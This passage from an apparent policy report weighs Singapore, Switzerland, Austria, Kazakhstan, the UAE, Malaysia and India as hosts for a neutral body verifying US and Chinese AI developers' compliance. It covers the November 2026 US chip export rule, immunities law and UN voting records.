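Judging each dispute on its merits, as Singapore's government promises to do, is close to an attestor's job. But Russia was a fairly easy test of that promise, since Singapore trades far more with China and the United States. If policy follows Singapore's interests, as Wong's formula suggests, American and Chinese officials have to ask what those interests would be once an attestor had found a violation.

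Singapore's military ties lean towards the United States. American ships and aircraft use its bases under a 1990 agreement that Trump and Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, extended in 2019 to 2035, and Singapore is buying American F-35 fighters. China is Singapore's largest partner in goods trade. Beijing has tolerated this combination for decades, though it has sometimes objected. In November 2016 Hong Kong's customs service seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles on their way home from exercises in Taiwan and kept them for two months. Hong Kong said a licence was missing and later prosecuted the shipping company. Many observers saw a warning from Beijing, which had protested about Singapore's military links with Taiwan. Singapore got the vehicles back without announcing any change of policy. An attestor that shipped hard drives through Hong Kong would risk having them seized too.

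### Getting both sides into one room

Singapore's best credential as a host is its ability to bring American and Chinese experts together. On 26 April 2025 it gathered more than 100 people from 11 countries to discuss AI safety research. The participants included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and staff from several governments' AI safety institutes. The meeting led to the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published that May.

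The document sorts research into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy ones, and controlling them after release. It lists research problems and contains no commitments for an attestor to check. Two of the problems are ones an attestor would face: how to give outside auditors deep access to a model without letting anyone steal it, and how features built into the hardware might help monitor what AI systems are doing. Chinese and American scientists could therefore agree in public that these questions deserve work, which is useful, although agreeing on a research question requires almost nothing of a government.

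Singapore's AI safety institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, has also run tests with institutes from other countries. In 2025 they tested two AI models in ten languages, including Mandarin. A later exercise tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive data or help with fraud. The practical lessons apply to compliance verification because two laboratories that run the same test in slightly different ways can get different results, and an attestor would have to settle such differences before its results could affect anyone's reputation.

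But the institutes belonged to the international network that began without China. The language exercise also used open-weight models, which anyone could download, so Singapore did not have to keep anything confidential. These exercises are good evidence that Singapore can organise a technical team, but not that a Chinese developer would give that team its training records.

### Immunities and two useful precedents

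The International Organisations (Immunities and Privileges) Act lets Singapore's president, on the government's advice, grant an organisation immunity from lawsuits, tax relief, and protection for its premises and archives. The act is written mainly for bodies whose members include Singapore and at least one foreign government. An attestor with only two members, the United States and China, might therefore have to admit Singapore as a third member or ask parliament for a special law. The governing party has held a large majority since independence, so parliament would pass a special law quickly, but a later government with the same majority could amend it at the same speed. The attestor would therefore also want a treaty.

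Two organisations in Singapore already serve both China and the United States. The secretariat of APEC, the Asia-Pacific forum, has been there since 1993. The other, which is less well known, is the information centre of ReCAAP, an agreement against piracy in Asian waters. Member governments, including China and the United States, report attacks on ships to the centre, which checks and shares the reports. The centre is a reasonable model for the AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September, if they ever want an intermediary. However, ReCAAP's members face a common enemy in pirates, and they don't have to admit any wrongdoing when they report an attack.

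### The chip rule of November 2026

Both organisations run on ordinary office equipment, but a computing site needs advanced chips, which the United States has just made harder to bring into Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule released on 16 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers the risk of chips being diverted to unauthorised users higher than normal in these countries. The commerce secretary can add other countries.

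The licence requirement applies even to a single chip. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, which the new rule formally repeals, the 750-chip site described earlier would have fitted within a single buyer's yearly allowance. BIS would now decide each application individually. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what BIS will consider: American security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how closely the country coordinates with BIS on enforcement.

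The last of these would put Singapore in an awkward position. To keep receiving chips, it has to help an American agency trace them, and much of what that agency wants to know concerns Chinese companies. The more effectively Singapore helps, the more reason Beijing has to wonder what other information it shares with the United States.

Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American parent, do not need this licence if the exporter files monthly reports on the chips and their recipients. An American cloud company could therefore equip a verification site in Singapore more easily than the Singaporean government could, but relying on one would conflict with the project's purpose of avoiding dependence on either rival. Trump's remarks of 20 November against American data centres abroad also make this route uncertain, and according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US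 Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), it is unclear how they might become policy.

The rule's text makes it effective on publication in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that it was published and took effect on 19 November 2026. Garekar's *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026) instead gave the effective date as 90 days after publication. The 90 days are a grace period for data centres that were already selling large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. These data centres have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and applying by then is not enough. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but the comment period does not delay either date.

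### A limit on computing for Chinese companies

The rule's other main part applies everywhere, including Switzerland. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips had been renting them in other countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that rented chips abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). American policy had long allowed such rentals in principle. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that position to a January 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that selling computing power over a network was not an export.

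A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s. The same applies to companies headquartered in Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes. If a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips, the change of use requires a licence even if no chips move.

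| Site | Licence to bring in the chips | Licence above 12 million TPP for Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| In Singapore, run by a local or international body | Yes | Yes |
| In Singapore, run by an American company | No, but monthly reports | Yes |
| In Switzerland | Not under the new country list | Yes |

A lawsuit could change the answers in the second column. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) observes that BIS appears to be claiming a wider power than before by regulating a service that foreigners sell, and that BIS had earlier urged Congress to grant it such a power by law. A court could rule that BIS needs that law first. The licence requirement for shipping chips to Singapore rests on much older legal authority, so it would probably remain in place even if a court struck down the limit on rentals.

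### Would testing a Chinese model need a licence?

Officials wrote the rule with commercial customers in mind, so applying it to an attestor requires inference. An example of an attestor would be a site in Singapore that re-runs parts of a Chinese developer's training, as in the check described earlier, and releases only a yes or no.

A verification site might need a licence because the rule covers computing that a data centre provides "to or for" a Chinese company, directly or indirectly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS reads "for" broadly enough to include a non-Chinese customer who takes part in training a model for a Chinese company. Re-running part of a training run is itself training, at least mechanically. The rule's only stated exemption for a type of use is for systems that recommend products or content to shoppers and social media users, so it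 plainly does not cover a verification site.

A lawyer could argue the opposite, that the computing was for the attestor or for the American government that had asked for the check. The Chinese developer would not choose what ran on the chips and would receive neither a model nor an improvement to one. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from using American chips to build advanced AI, and a site that checks whether they have built too much serves a similar purpose.

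The first argument seems closer to the rule's wording, while the second seems closer to its purpose. A supplier that misinterpreted the rule would face American penalties, so it would probably refuse to ship above the limit without a licence or written advice from BIS.

The 750-chip site would stay just under the limit. The first of two complications is an older control on chips destined for Chinese companies. According to Holland & Knight, BIS maintains that this control has always covered data centres where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the computing. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about past arrangements significant but contestable. An attestor that divided its computing time evenly between American and Chinese developers could argue well that no Chinese company used more than half, and fairness would require a roughly even split anyway.

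The second complication arises if an attestor has sites in several countries, because BIS adds up computing across "linked" data centres, meaning sites networked to share work and copy data between them. Two 750-chip sites, in Geneva and Singapore, would together provide nearly 24 million TPP. They would probably count as linked if one took over work when the other was busy, but probably not if each repeated a check independently and they exchanged only their verdicts. It is also unclear, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note, whether operators must add together the computing they give to separate Chinese customers. This matters because an attestor would have several Chinese developers to check.

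One helpful change in the rule removes the AI Diffusion Rule's control on exporting the weights of advanced models. An American developer that sent encrypted weights to Singapore for testing would no longer need a licence on that ground, but might need one on other grounds.

Using Chinese chips would not remove the risk of breaching US export rules. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend processors anywhere in the world could breach those rules, because their production had probably used American technology without permission. A site that needed Huawei chips to repeat a Chinese training run exactly would therefore want written assurance from the US government about those chips as well.

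US chip controls would not stop the United States and China from opening a site that both wanted, since Washington could issue the licences. But chips fail and become obsolete, and American officials could delay the licence for each replacement, perhaps when the attestor was about to report on an American company. The agreement could reduce this risk by including licences that last as long as the agreement does, and by requiring the site to stock several years' worth of spare chips before its first inspection.

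### Singapore's reply and the Megaspeed case

Within hours, two Singaporean ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the measure and talking to American officials about how Singaporean companies could keep trusted access to chips, as Garekar reported. They added that Singapore did not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' laws, including export controls. In the statement, they did not complain that the rule was unfair or threaten to respond. Singapore is small and depends on American technology, so it had little to gain from doing either, though its ministers may have been blunter in private.

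The statement goes further to accommodate Washington than Singapore's law requires. Singapore enforces UN sanctions and its own list of controlled goods, and has previously said that it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls. Its prosecutors have instead used domestic fraud law. In early 2025 they charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about where servers would end up. The case plainly also served an American purpose.

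Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power across South-East Asia, is the best-known current case. American authorities began investigating it in 2024 for possible breaches of export controls, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*. Singapore is also investigating it. Megaspeed said in November that it complies with all applicable laws, including American export controls. Bessent said that four American agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, but that the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not done so.

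The investigations suggest that an attestor's staff might have trouble getting facts from Washington. Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, particularly over the American server maker Super Micro. The US agencies may have had reasons to hold back, such as protecting their own cases. But an attestor that counts chips would need sales records from American companies, and Singapore, a friendly government with police powers, has apparently struggled to get less information than that.

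BIS also says in the rule that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with measures that go beyond chips: import restrictions, stricter licensing or a lower standing in the American export control system. Singapore could face these penalties because of one private company's failure, and that risk could make it nervous about the attestor even if Washington never mentioned the attestor.

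### Beijing's hold on companies that leave

China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese interests. It directed the complaint at Washington, not Singapore. Beijing's pressure on Singapore is easier to see in how it treats Chinese companies that have moved there.

Developers in China built Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks for users. The company behind it moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and laid off many of its Chinese staff. That December, the US company Meta agreed to buy it for a reported $2 billion or more. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. Press reports in March said the authorities had stopped two founders from leaving China. In April, the government prohibited the takeover and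 told the parties to undo it.

Beijing did not want an American competitor to acquire Chinese technology and engineers, a motive unrelated to Singapore. Even so, the company's Singaporean headquarters did not put it out of Beijing's reach. The clothing retailer Shein had a milder version of the same experience. It had also moved its headquarters from China to Singapore but still sought Chinese approval before selling shares abroad.

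American rules similarly give more weight to a company's origins and owners than to its address. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security on 31 May 2026, states that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it is located. An attestor created by treaty would have an advantage over Manus and Megaspeed because it would have no Chinese or American parent. Its employees would still have citizenship and family ties, however, and a Chinese engineer who went home for the new year could face the same travel restrictions as the founders of Manus.

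### Location: offices before chips

Singapore would be a good place for an attestor's headquarters. Its law can provide the immunities, its officials work in English and many also speak Mandarin, and both powers have diplomats nearby.

Singapore is a weaker choice than Switzerland for a computing site, because chips sent there need one more licence and US officials already suspect that chips pass through it to China. The gap could close if BIS added Switzerland to its list or removed Singapore from it. A small site in Singapore would also be useful for checking results from Geneva, even if its hardware were a few years old.

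Secrecy is harder to assess. Singapore has strict official secrets laws and closely regulates its press, so a leak to a newspaper is less likely than in Switzerland. For the same reason, the public might never learn that the government had pressured an inspector. Journalists eventually exposed the Crypto AG affair, but Singaporean journalists seem unlikely to expose a similar case. Both rivals would therefore need their own people inside the site, with a right to report home if anyone interfered.

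### Sponsor: a rich state with shares in the developers

Singapore could easily afford the cost. In 2018 it spent about S$16 million hosting Trump's one-day meeting with North Korean leader Kim Jong Un. That is more than half the price of the chips in the example site.

Singapore's investments are a bigger difficulty. GIC, which manages the country's reserves, co-led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February 2026, and Temasek, another state-owned investor, has long held shares in the Chinese technology companies Alibaba and Tencent. A finding against one of these developers could cost Singapore money. Holdings on both sides may partly offset each other, but a Chinese official would reasonably ask which is larger. Singapore would have to either sell the stakes or disclose them and keep its investment managers away from the attestor.

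Trade pressure would work on Singapore too. In April 2025 Trump imposed a 10% tariff on its goods, although the two countries have had a free trade agreement since 2004 and the United States runs a trade surplus with Singapore. Prime Minister Wong told parliament that this was not how one treats a friend, but he did not retaliate. Singapore would be useful in a group of sponsors, but relying on it alone would be risky.

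### Staff: people who can read both sides' records

Few countries have as many engineers as Singapore who can work in both English and Chinese. If an inspector can read a Chinese developer's code comments and an American developer's emails without a translator, one fewer person could leak what they contain. Singapore's safety institute and universities could train such inspectors, and the joint tests have already given some of them relevant practice.

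The same languages make Singaporeans attractive to intelligence services. In 2020 a Singaporean doctoral student pleaded guilty in Washington to working for Chinese intelligence. He had used a fake consulting firm to collect reports from Americans. One conviction is no basis for judging Singaporeans in general, but American security officials will remember it when they review a list of inspectors. The pool of candidates is also small, and American and Chinese technology companies with offices in the city employ much of it. The attestor would do best to hire Singaporeans as part of a multinational team and to have inspectors work in pairs.

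### Appointing authority: experience with awkward rooms

Singapore, like Switzerland, is best suited to appointing the attestor's members. It is one of the busiest centres for international arbitration, and its institutions routinely appoint arbitrators when companies from different countries cannot agree on one. In August 2019, the United States and China both signed a UN treaty in Singapore on enforcing settlements reached through commercial mediation.

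Singapore's diplomats have comparable experience with governments. Burhan Gafoor chaired the UN working group on security in the use of digital technology from 2021 to 2025 and got the United States, China and Russia to accept a final report by consensus while Russia was at war in Ukraine. That skill would help the chair of a disputes panel, though ruling that a great power has cheated is different from seeking consensus.

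China has one specific reason to hesitate about Singapore, because Singapore's Daren Tang defeated China's candidate to lead the World Intellectual Property Organization in 2020. China has worked with Tang since then and may not hold the defeat against Singapore. The United States and China could avoid the issue by copying the *Alabama* tribunal, in which three outside countries each named a member, and making Singapore one of the three.

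## Other candidate states, compared by conduct, votes and surveys

If Switzerland and Singapore each named one member of a disputes panel, a third country would have to name another. Five other countries are worth considering for that role or a larger one. Austria hosts nuclear inspectors, Kazakhstan stores nuclear fuel for an international agency, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is building some of the world's largest data centres. Malaysia polices the re-export of American chips under its own law, and India has chaired ceasefire commissions with members from both Cold War blocs. Each has a drawback serious enough to rule it out for some of the work.

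### Austria and the nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency has had its headquarters in Vienna since 1957, so Austrian officials have nearly seventy years' experience of hosting inspectors whose findings anger governments. The agency's inspectors wipe surfaces in nuclear plants to collect dust, and its laboratory near Vienna replaces each sample's label with a code before sending it to laboratories in other countries, so the analysts there don't know which government they might be incriminating. An attestor could usefully hide developers' names from its assessors in the same way, though a model's source code might reveal who developed it.

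Vienna also houses the organisation that is preparing for the nuclear test ban treaty, which the United States and China have both signed but not ratified. Its data centre collects readings from about 300 monitoring stations, some of them on American and Chinese soil, and passes them to member governments. Austria therefore has experience of hosting a technical monitoring system that serves both rivals, although that system shares its raw data and an attestor would have to keep its data secret.

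Austria's membership of the European Union counts decisively against it. A constitutional law of 1955 bars the country from joining military alliances or hosting foreign bases, but Austria applies EU sanctions, including some on Chinese companies for supplying Russia's war effort. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the EU also joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Austria has not signed separately. Any EU government can veto new sanctions, so Austria could in principle block a measure that would hurt the attestor, but it would have to hold out against the other 26 members.

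Espionage is another worry. Austrian law long punished spying only if it harmed Austria, which helped make Vienna attractive to foreign agents. After police arrested a former Austrian intelligence officer in March 2024 on suspicion of spying for Russia, ministers promised to widen the law. An attestor would need the wider law in force before it moved to Austria.

### Kazakhstan's fuel bank and its two memberships

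Kazakhstan stores up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel for nuclear power plants, in a reserve in the city of Oskemen that belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency. If a supplier cuts off a member country for political reasons, that country can apply to buy from the reserve. The agency's board set the conditions in advance, including that inspectors have found no diversion of nuclear material in the country, and the agency's director general decides whether the buyer meets them. Because Kazakhstan is landlocked, its officials and the agency had to arrange transit through Russia and China.

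The strongest point in Kazakhstan's favour is that it guards a reserve of nuclear fuel without controlling who gets it. A store of encrypted records or spare chips could work the same way. Kazakhstan has shown that it can store the fuel safely, but no country is known to have drawn on the reserve, so Kazakhstan has yet to show that it would release the fuel in a crisis against a neighbour's wishes.

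The main argument against Kazakhstan is its close ties to its neighbours, Russia and China. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) called it one of Russia's greatest allies and China's main partner in Central Asia. Kazakhstan belongs to Russia's military alliance, the Collective Security Treaty Organization. In January 2022 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev asked the alliance for troops to help put down unrest, and they arrived within days. He has since kept some distance from Moscow over Ukraine, but American officials would still be reluctant to send a company's model weights to a country that might ask Russia for soldiers again.

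In 2026 Kazakhstan also became a test of whether a country can belong to both American-led and Chinese-led AI groups. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026) records that the country joined the American initiative on 25 June, the first in its region to do so. Three weeks later it signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), China's new body in Shanghai. President Tokayev proposed Astana as WAICO's regional centre, according to ANKASAM's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Multi-Vector Policy in Central Asia*.

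In August, AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026) carried a Reuters report on a draft State Department letter to dozens of countries. Outlook Business' *China Or US?* quotes the letter, whose message an American official summarized as "you can't have it both ways". Under the draft, Pax Silica was "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", and members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

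Officials in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan reacted with scorn, according to bne IntelliNews' *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* notes that in October Kazakhstan was still the only country in both initiatives. This is mildly encouraging for bridging states, but it is not publicly known whether Washington sent the letter, and ignoring a leaked draft carries no penalty.

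### The UAE's chips and their conditions

A computing site in the UAE could easily find space and electricity. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes plans for Stargate UAE, a ten-square-mile campus near Abu Dhabi whose first phase would hold around 100,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Under a preliminary agreement with Washington, the country might import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. About 100,000 would go to G42, an AI company that the Emirati government effectively controls, and 400,000 to American companies operating there.

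By November 2025 the US Commerce Department had authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The verification site described earlier would need 750 H100s, about 2% of that number. It would need even fewer GB300s, because each is much faster than an H100.

Chavez expected American export licences for Emirati data centres to prohibit Chinese technology and personnel and to give the United States inspection rights. A mutually verified data centre must give both countries the same access, so under those terms no existing Emirati site could become one unless the United States rewrote the licences.

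One arrangement in the UAE is still worth copying. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the companies signed a binding security agreement that the American and Emirati governments had helped to negotiate. Microsoft runs its machines inside G42's data centre, so the owner of the building does not operate the computers. A joint committee is meant to review compliance every quarter, and disputes go to arbitration in London instead of the Emirati courts. An attestor could ask a host for the same separation of owner and operator, with a joint American and Chinese operator in Microsoft's place.

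The UAE is also exposed to attack. In March 2026 Amazon reported that drone strikes had damaged its data centres in the UAE and Bahrain during the conflict with Iran. That July the United States relaxed its chip restrictions on the UAE after Emirati support in the conflict, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. China could reasonably conclude that the UAE's chip supply depends on its usefulness to the United States.

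### Malaysia's permit rule and trade agreement

In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance AI chips of American origin. The government acted ten days after press reports that Washington was drafting restrictions on chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. Whatever the motive, Malaysia is gaining experience in recording where chips go, which would be useful for an attestor. It also has experience in the hardware trade. Starr (2026), in *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*, cites an International Monetary Fund ranking that puts Malaysia fourth in the world in net exports of AI-related hardware.

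However, Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed a trade agreement in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025 in which Malaysia promised to align itself with unilateral American export controls and to keep its companies from undermining them. This goes considerably further than Switzerland's trade text, which contains only an intention to strengthen cooperation. The US Supreme Court has since struck down the tariffs that gave Malaysia its main reason to sign, so it is unclear how much practical force the promise still has. But Chinese officials would be very unlikely to let a Malaysian inspector count their chips while the promise remains in the agreement.

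Malaysia has not fully aligned with the United States. It became a founding signatory of the Shanghai organisation nine months after the trade deal, and it has stayed out of Pax Silica. Its compliance also brought it little benefit, since the US chip rule of November 2026 requires a licence for shipments to Malaysia, as it does for shipments to Singapore.

Malaysia's diplomacy may be its more useful asset. In July 2025 Anwar brought the leaders of Thailand and Cambodia together to agree a ceasefire. American and Chinese representatives attended, and Malaysia led the observers who then went to the border. Fighting resumed that December. Malaysia could plausibly serve as an appointing authority or supply inspectors for registers and seals, but it is a poor place for a computing site.

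### India as a chair that ruled against both sides

India chaired the commission on prisoners of war in Korea and then had a harder assignment in Indochina. The Geneva agreements of 1954 created commissions to supervise the ceasefires in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, each with an Indian chairman and members from Canada and Poland. With three member countries, each commission could usually decide by majority, whereas the four neutrals in Korea had deadlocked.

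In June 1962 the Vietnam commission issued a report that found against both sides. India and Canada concluded that North Vietnam had sent armed men and supplies into the South, and that South Vietnam had accepted more American military aid than the agreement allowed and entered what amounted to a military alliance with Washington. Poland dissented. No commission in Korea produced a comparable report. The Vietnam report changed almost nothing, because nobody was willing to enforce it and the war was already growing.

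China accepted India in these roles when the two countries were on good terms. Four months after the report they fought a border war, and in 2020 another border clash killed at least 20 Indian and four Chinese soldiers. India has since banned hundreds of Chinese apps, and Starr lists it among the members of Pax Silica. Relations have improved lately, and direct flights resumed in October 2025, but Beijing still seems very unlikely to accept an Indian chairman with a casting vote over a Chinese laboratory. India has a great many engineers and could still sit on a panel as an American nominee.

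### A rival seat in Shanghai

China has its own candidate for the seat of international AI cooperation. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the founding members that signed on 16 July included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and by mid-August there were 38 signatories.

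Signing the agreement is a separate step from joining the organisation. In November, China became the first of the 38 signatories to ratify the agreement, and the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The Russian government accepted the agreement later that month.

The treaty's terms suit a development agency better than an inspectorate. Anna Sytnik, a Russian specialist on an expert council on the BRICS group of emerging economies, reviewed them in a column for the newspaper Kommersant in September 2026. Each member has one vote in a council that seeks consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority. The organisation covers only civilian uses of AI and has no standing body of independent technical experts. Members settle disputes by consultation, with no binding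 arbitration. The organisation may take voluntary contributions from governments, companies and individuals, and the treaty sets no limit on one donor's share.

Almost all of these terms would be wrong for an attestor. If the United States joined as the 39th member, the other members could overrule it with 26 votes. A single government or company could provide most of the budget, and the civilian limit would exclude the leaders' pledge on military AI. Above all, the headquarters would be in one of the two countries under inspection, and neither Washington nor Beijing would accept a headquarters in the other's country.

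Outside observers are unenthusiastic about the organisation. Participants in a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise called it more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments, though they also questioned what Pax Silica had to offer. Sytnik, who writes from a friendly country, thinks the organisation has yet to prove that it is truly multilateral.

WAICO could still matter to a neutral host. China has promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, and some of them could become inspectors whom Beijing trusts. Membership could also become a test of loyalty. Sytnik reports that Singapore, which belongs to Pax Silica, is considering an invitation to join WAICO. If Washington enforced the rule in its draft letter, Singapore would have to offend one of the two governments whose confidence it would need as a host.

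### Votes, alliances and suppliers compared

Researchers usually measure how politically close a country is to a great power by its votes in the UN General Assembly. They compare thousands of votes, and the political scientists Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten developed a method that places every country on a single scale each year. Three votes on which the United States and China differed are enough to show how the comparison works.

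In March 2022 the Assembly deplored Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The United States voted yes and China abstained. Of the seven candidates, India and Kazakhstan abstained and the other five voted yes. In April 2022 the Assembly suspended Russia from the UN Human Rights Council. The United States voted yes and China voted no. Among the candidates, Austria and Switzerland voted yes, Kazakhstan voted no, and the other four abstained. In December 2023 the Assembly demanded a ceasefire in Gaza. China voted yes and the United States voted no. Austria was the only candidate that also voted no.

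A yes vote counts as 1, an abstention as 0.5 and a no as 0. A country's distance from a great power is the gap between their votes, added up over the three resolutions. It runs from 0, for identical votes, to 3.

| Country | Distance from US | Distance from China | Alliance ties | Chips and cloud services | Experience with inspectorates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 1.0 | 1.5 | None | American chips, mostly American cloud | Served in Korea; home of the Red Cross committee that visits prisoners |
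| Singapore | 1.5 | 1.0 | None, but US forces use its bases | American chips under licence; American and Chinese cloud | Hosts a centre for piracy reports |
| Austria | 0 | 2.5 | None, but in the EU | American chips, mostly American cloud | Hosts nuclear inspectors and test-ban monitors |
| Kazakhstan | 2.5 | 0 | Allied with Russia | American chips, much Chinese telecoms equipment | Hosts the nuclear fuel reserve |
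| UAE | 1.5 | 1.0 | None by treaty, but hosts US forces | American, with Chinese technology likely barred | None as host |
| Malaysia | 1.5 | 1.0 | Consults Britain, Australia and others on defence | American chips under licence; American and Chinese cloud | Led border observers in 2025 |
| India | 2.0 | 0.5 | None, but close defence ties with the US | American, with few Chinese suppliers | Chaired commissions in Korea and Indochina |

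No candidate is strong in every column. Austria has the best record with inspectorates and the votes furthest from China's. Switzerland, Singapore, the UAE and Malaysia come closest to the midpoint between the powers. The candidates hardly differ on chips, because they all rely on American processors.

The voting scores would change with a different choice of resolutions, and they can change with a new government in Washington. In February 2025 the United States voted against a resolution on Ukraine that European countries had put forward, and China abstained. Austria, Switzerland and Singapore voted for it, so all three were closer to China than to the United States on that vote.

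India's score shows a deeper flaw in using votes to measure neutrality. By these votes, India is four times as close to China as to the United States, yet it has fought China and buys American weapons. General Assembly votes cover Ukraine, Gaza and other public disputes, on which India has its own reasons to abstain, but not the question an attestor's host would face. The Assembly's two main AI resolutions of 2024, one led by the United States and the other by China, passed by consensus, so there are no recorded votes to compare.

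### What surveys add

Each year the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asks officials, academics, businesspeople, journalists and activists across South-East Asia which power the region should align with if it had to choose. In 2024, 50.5% of its 1,994 respondents chose China, but in 2025, 52.3% of 2,023 chose the United States. This swing within a year suggests that the answers reflect current events as much as settled loyalty.

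The differences between countries are larger. In 2024, about 75% of Malaysian respondents chose China, while about 62% of Singaporeans chose the United States. Malaysia and Singapore have identical scores in the voting comparison, so at least one of the two measures must be incomplete. The survey covers influential people, so it is more relevant to policy than a poll of the general public, but its question is about the whole region in a situation that every government there is trying to avoid.

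The Swiss university ETH Zurich surveys the country's voters on security policy every year. In January 2023, 91% of about 1,200 respondents wanted to keep neutrality and 75% supported the sanctions on Russia. By 2025, support for neutrality had slipped to 87%. These figures fit the result of the September 2026 vote. Unlike Russia, most Swiss people evidently see no conflict between neutrality and sanctions.

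In India, the Pew Research Center interviewed 2,611 adults in the spring of 2023 and found that 67% had an unfavourable view of China. These views fit the border clashes better than India's voting record does. They would also make it politically difficult for an Indian government to announce that a Chinese developer was innocent.

All three surveys measured opinion in possible host countries, about either the great powers or the country's own neutrality. But an attestor would need the confidence of officials and developers in the United States and China, and no well-known survey has polled them on which third country they would trust with their training records.

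### Conduct when chips are at stake

A few recent cases show, at least partly, what a government does when it might lose its supply of chips, which votes and opinion polls do not. G42 removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies around the time of its deal with Microsoft. Chavez describes these as voluntary corporate decisions under geopolitical influence. Malaysia introduced its permit rule within days of learning that American restrictions might be coming. Singapore responded to the November 2026 rule by promising not to condone evasion and asking for talks.

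The UAE, Malaysia and Singapore all voted closer to China than to the United States on the three resolutions, and all three accommodated Washington on chips. Kazakhstan is the exception so far, but it has faced only a draft letter, and nobody has reported a cut in its supply. If a verification site depended on American processors, the number of months of spare chips in storage would be a much better guide to the host's behaviour than its votes on Gaza.

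China could also put pressure on a host, for example by restricting sales of critical minerals. Outlook Business notes that Beijing has used its dominance in these minerals against the United States during their trade dispute. There is less evidence of how the candidates would respond to Chinese pressure, partly because Washington has made more explicit demands about AI.

These cases suggest that pressure would probably begin with requests about suppliers, staff and customers, which a small country could grant one at a time without ever altering a verdict. They do not prove that any of the governments would falsify a finding. G42 gained access to far better chips by removing Huawei's equipment, and Malaysia gave up little by requiring permits. Suppressing a verdict, by contrast, would break a treaty with both powers, and the host would have to fear China's reaction as well as America's.
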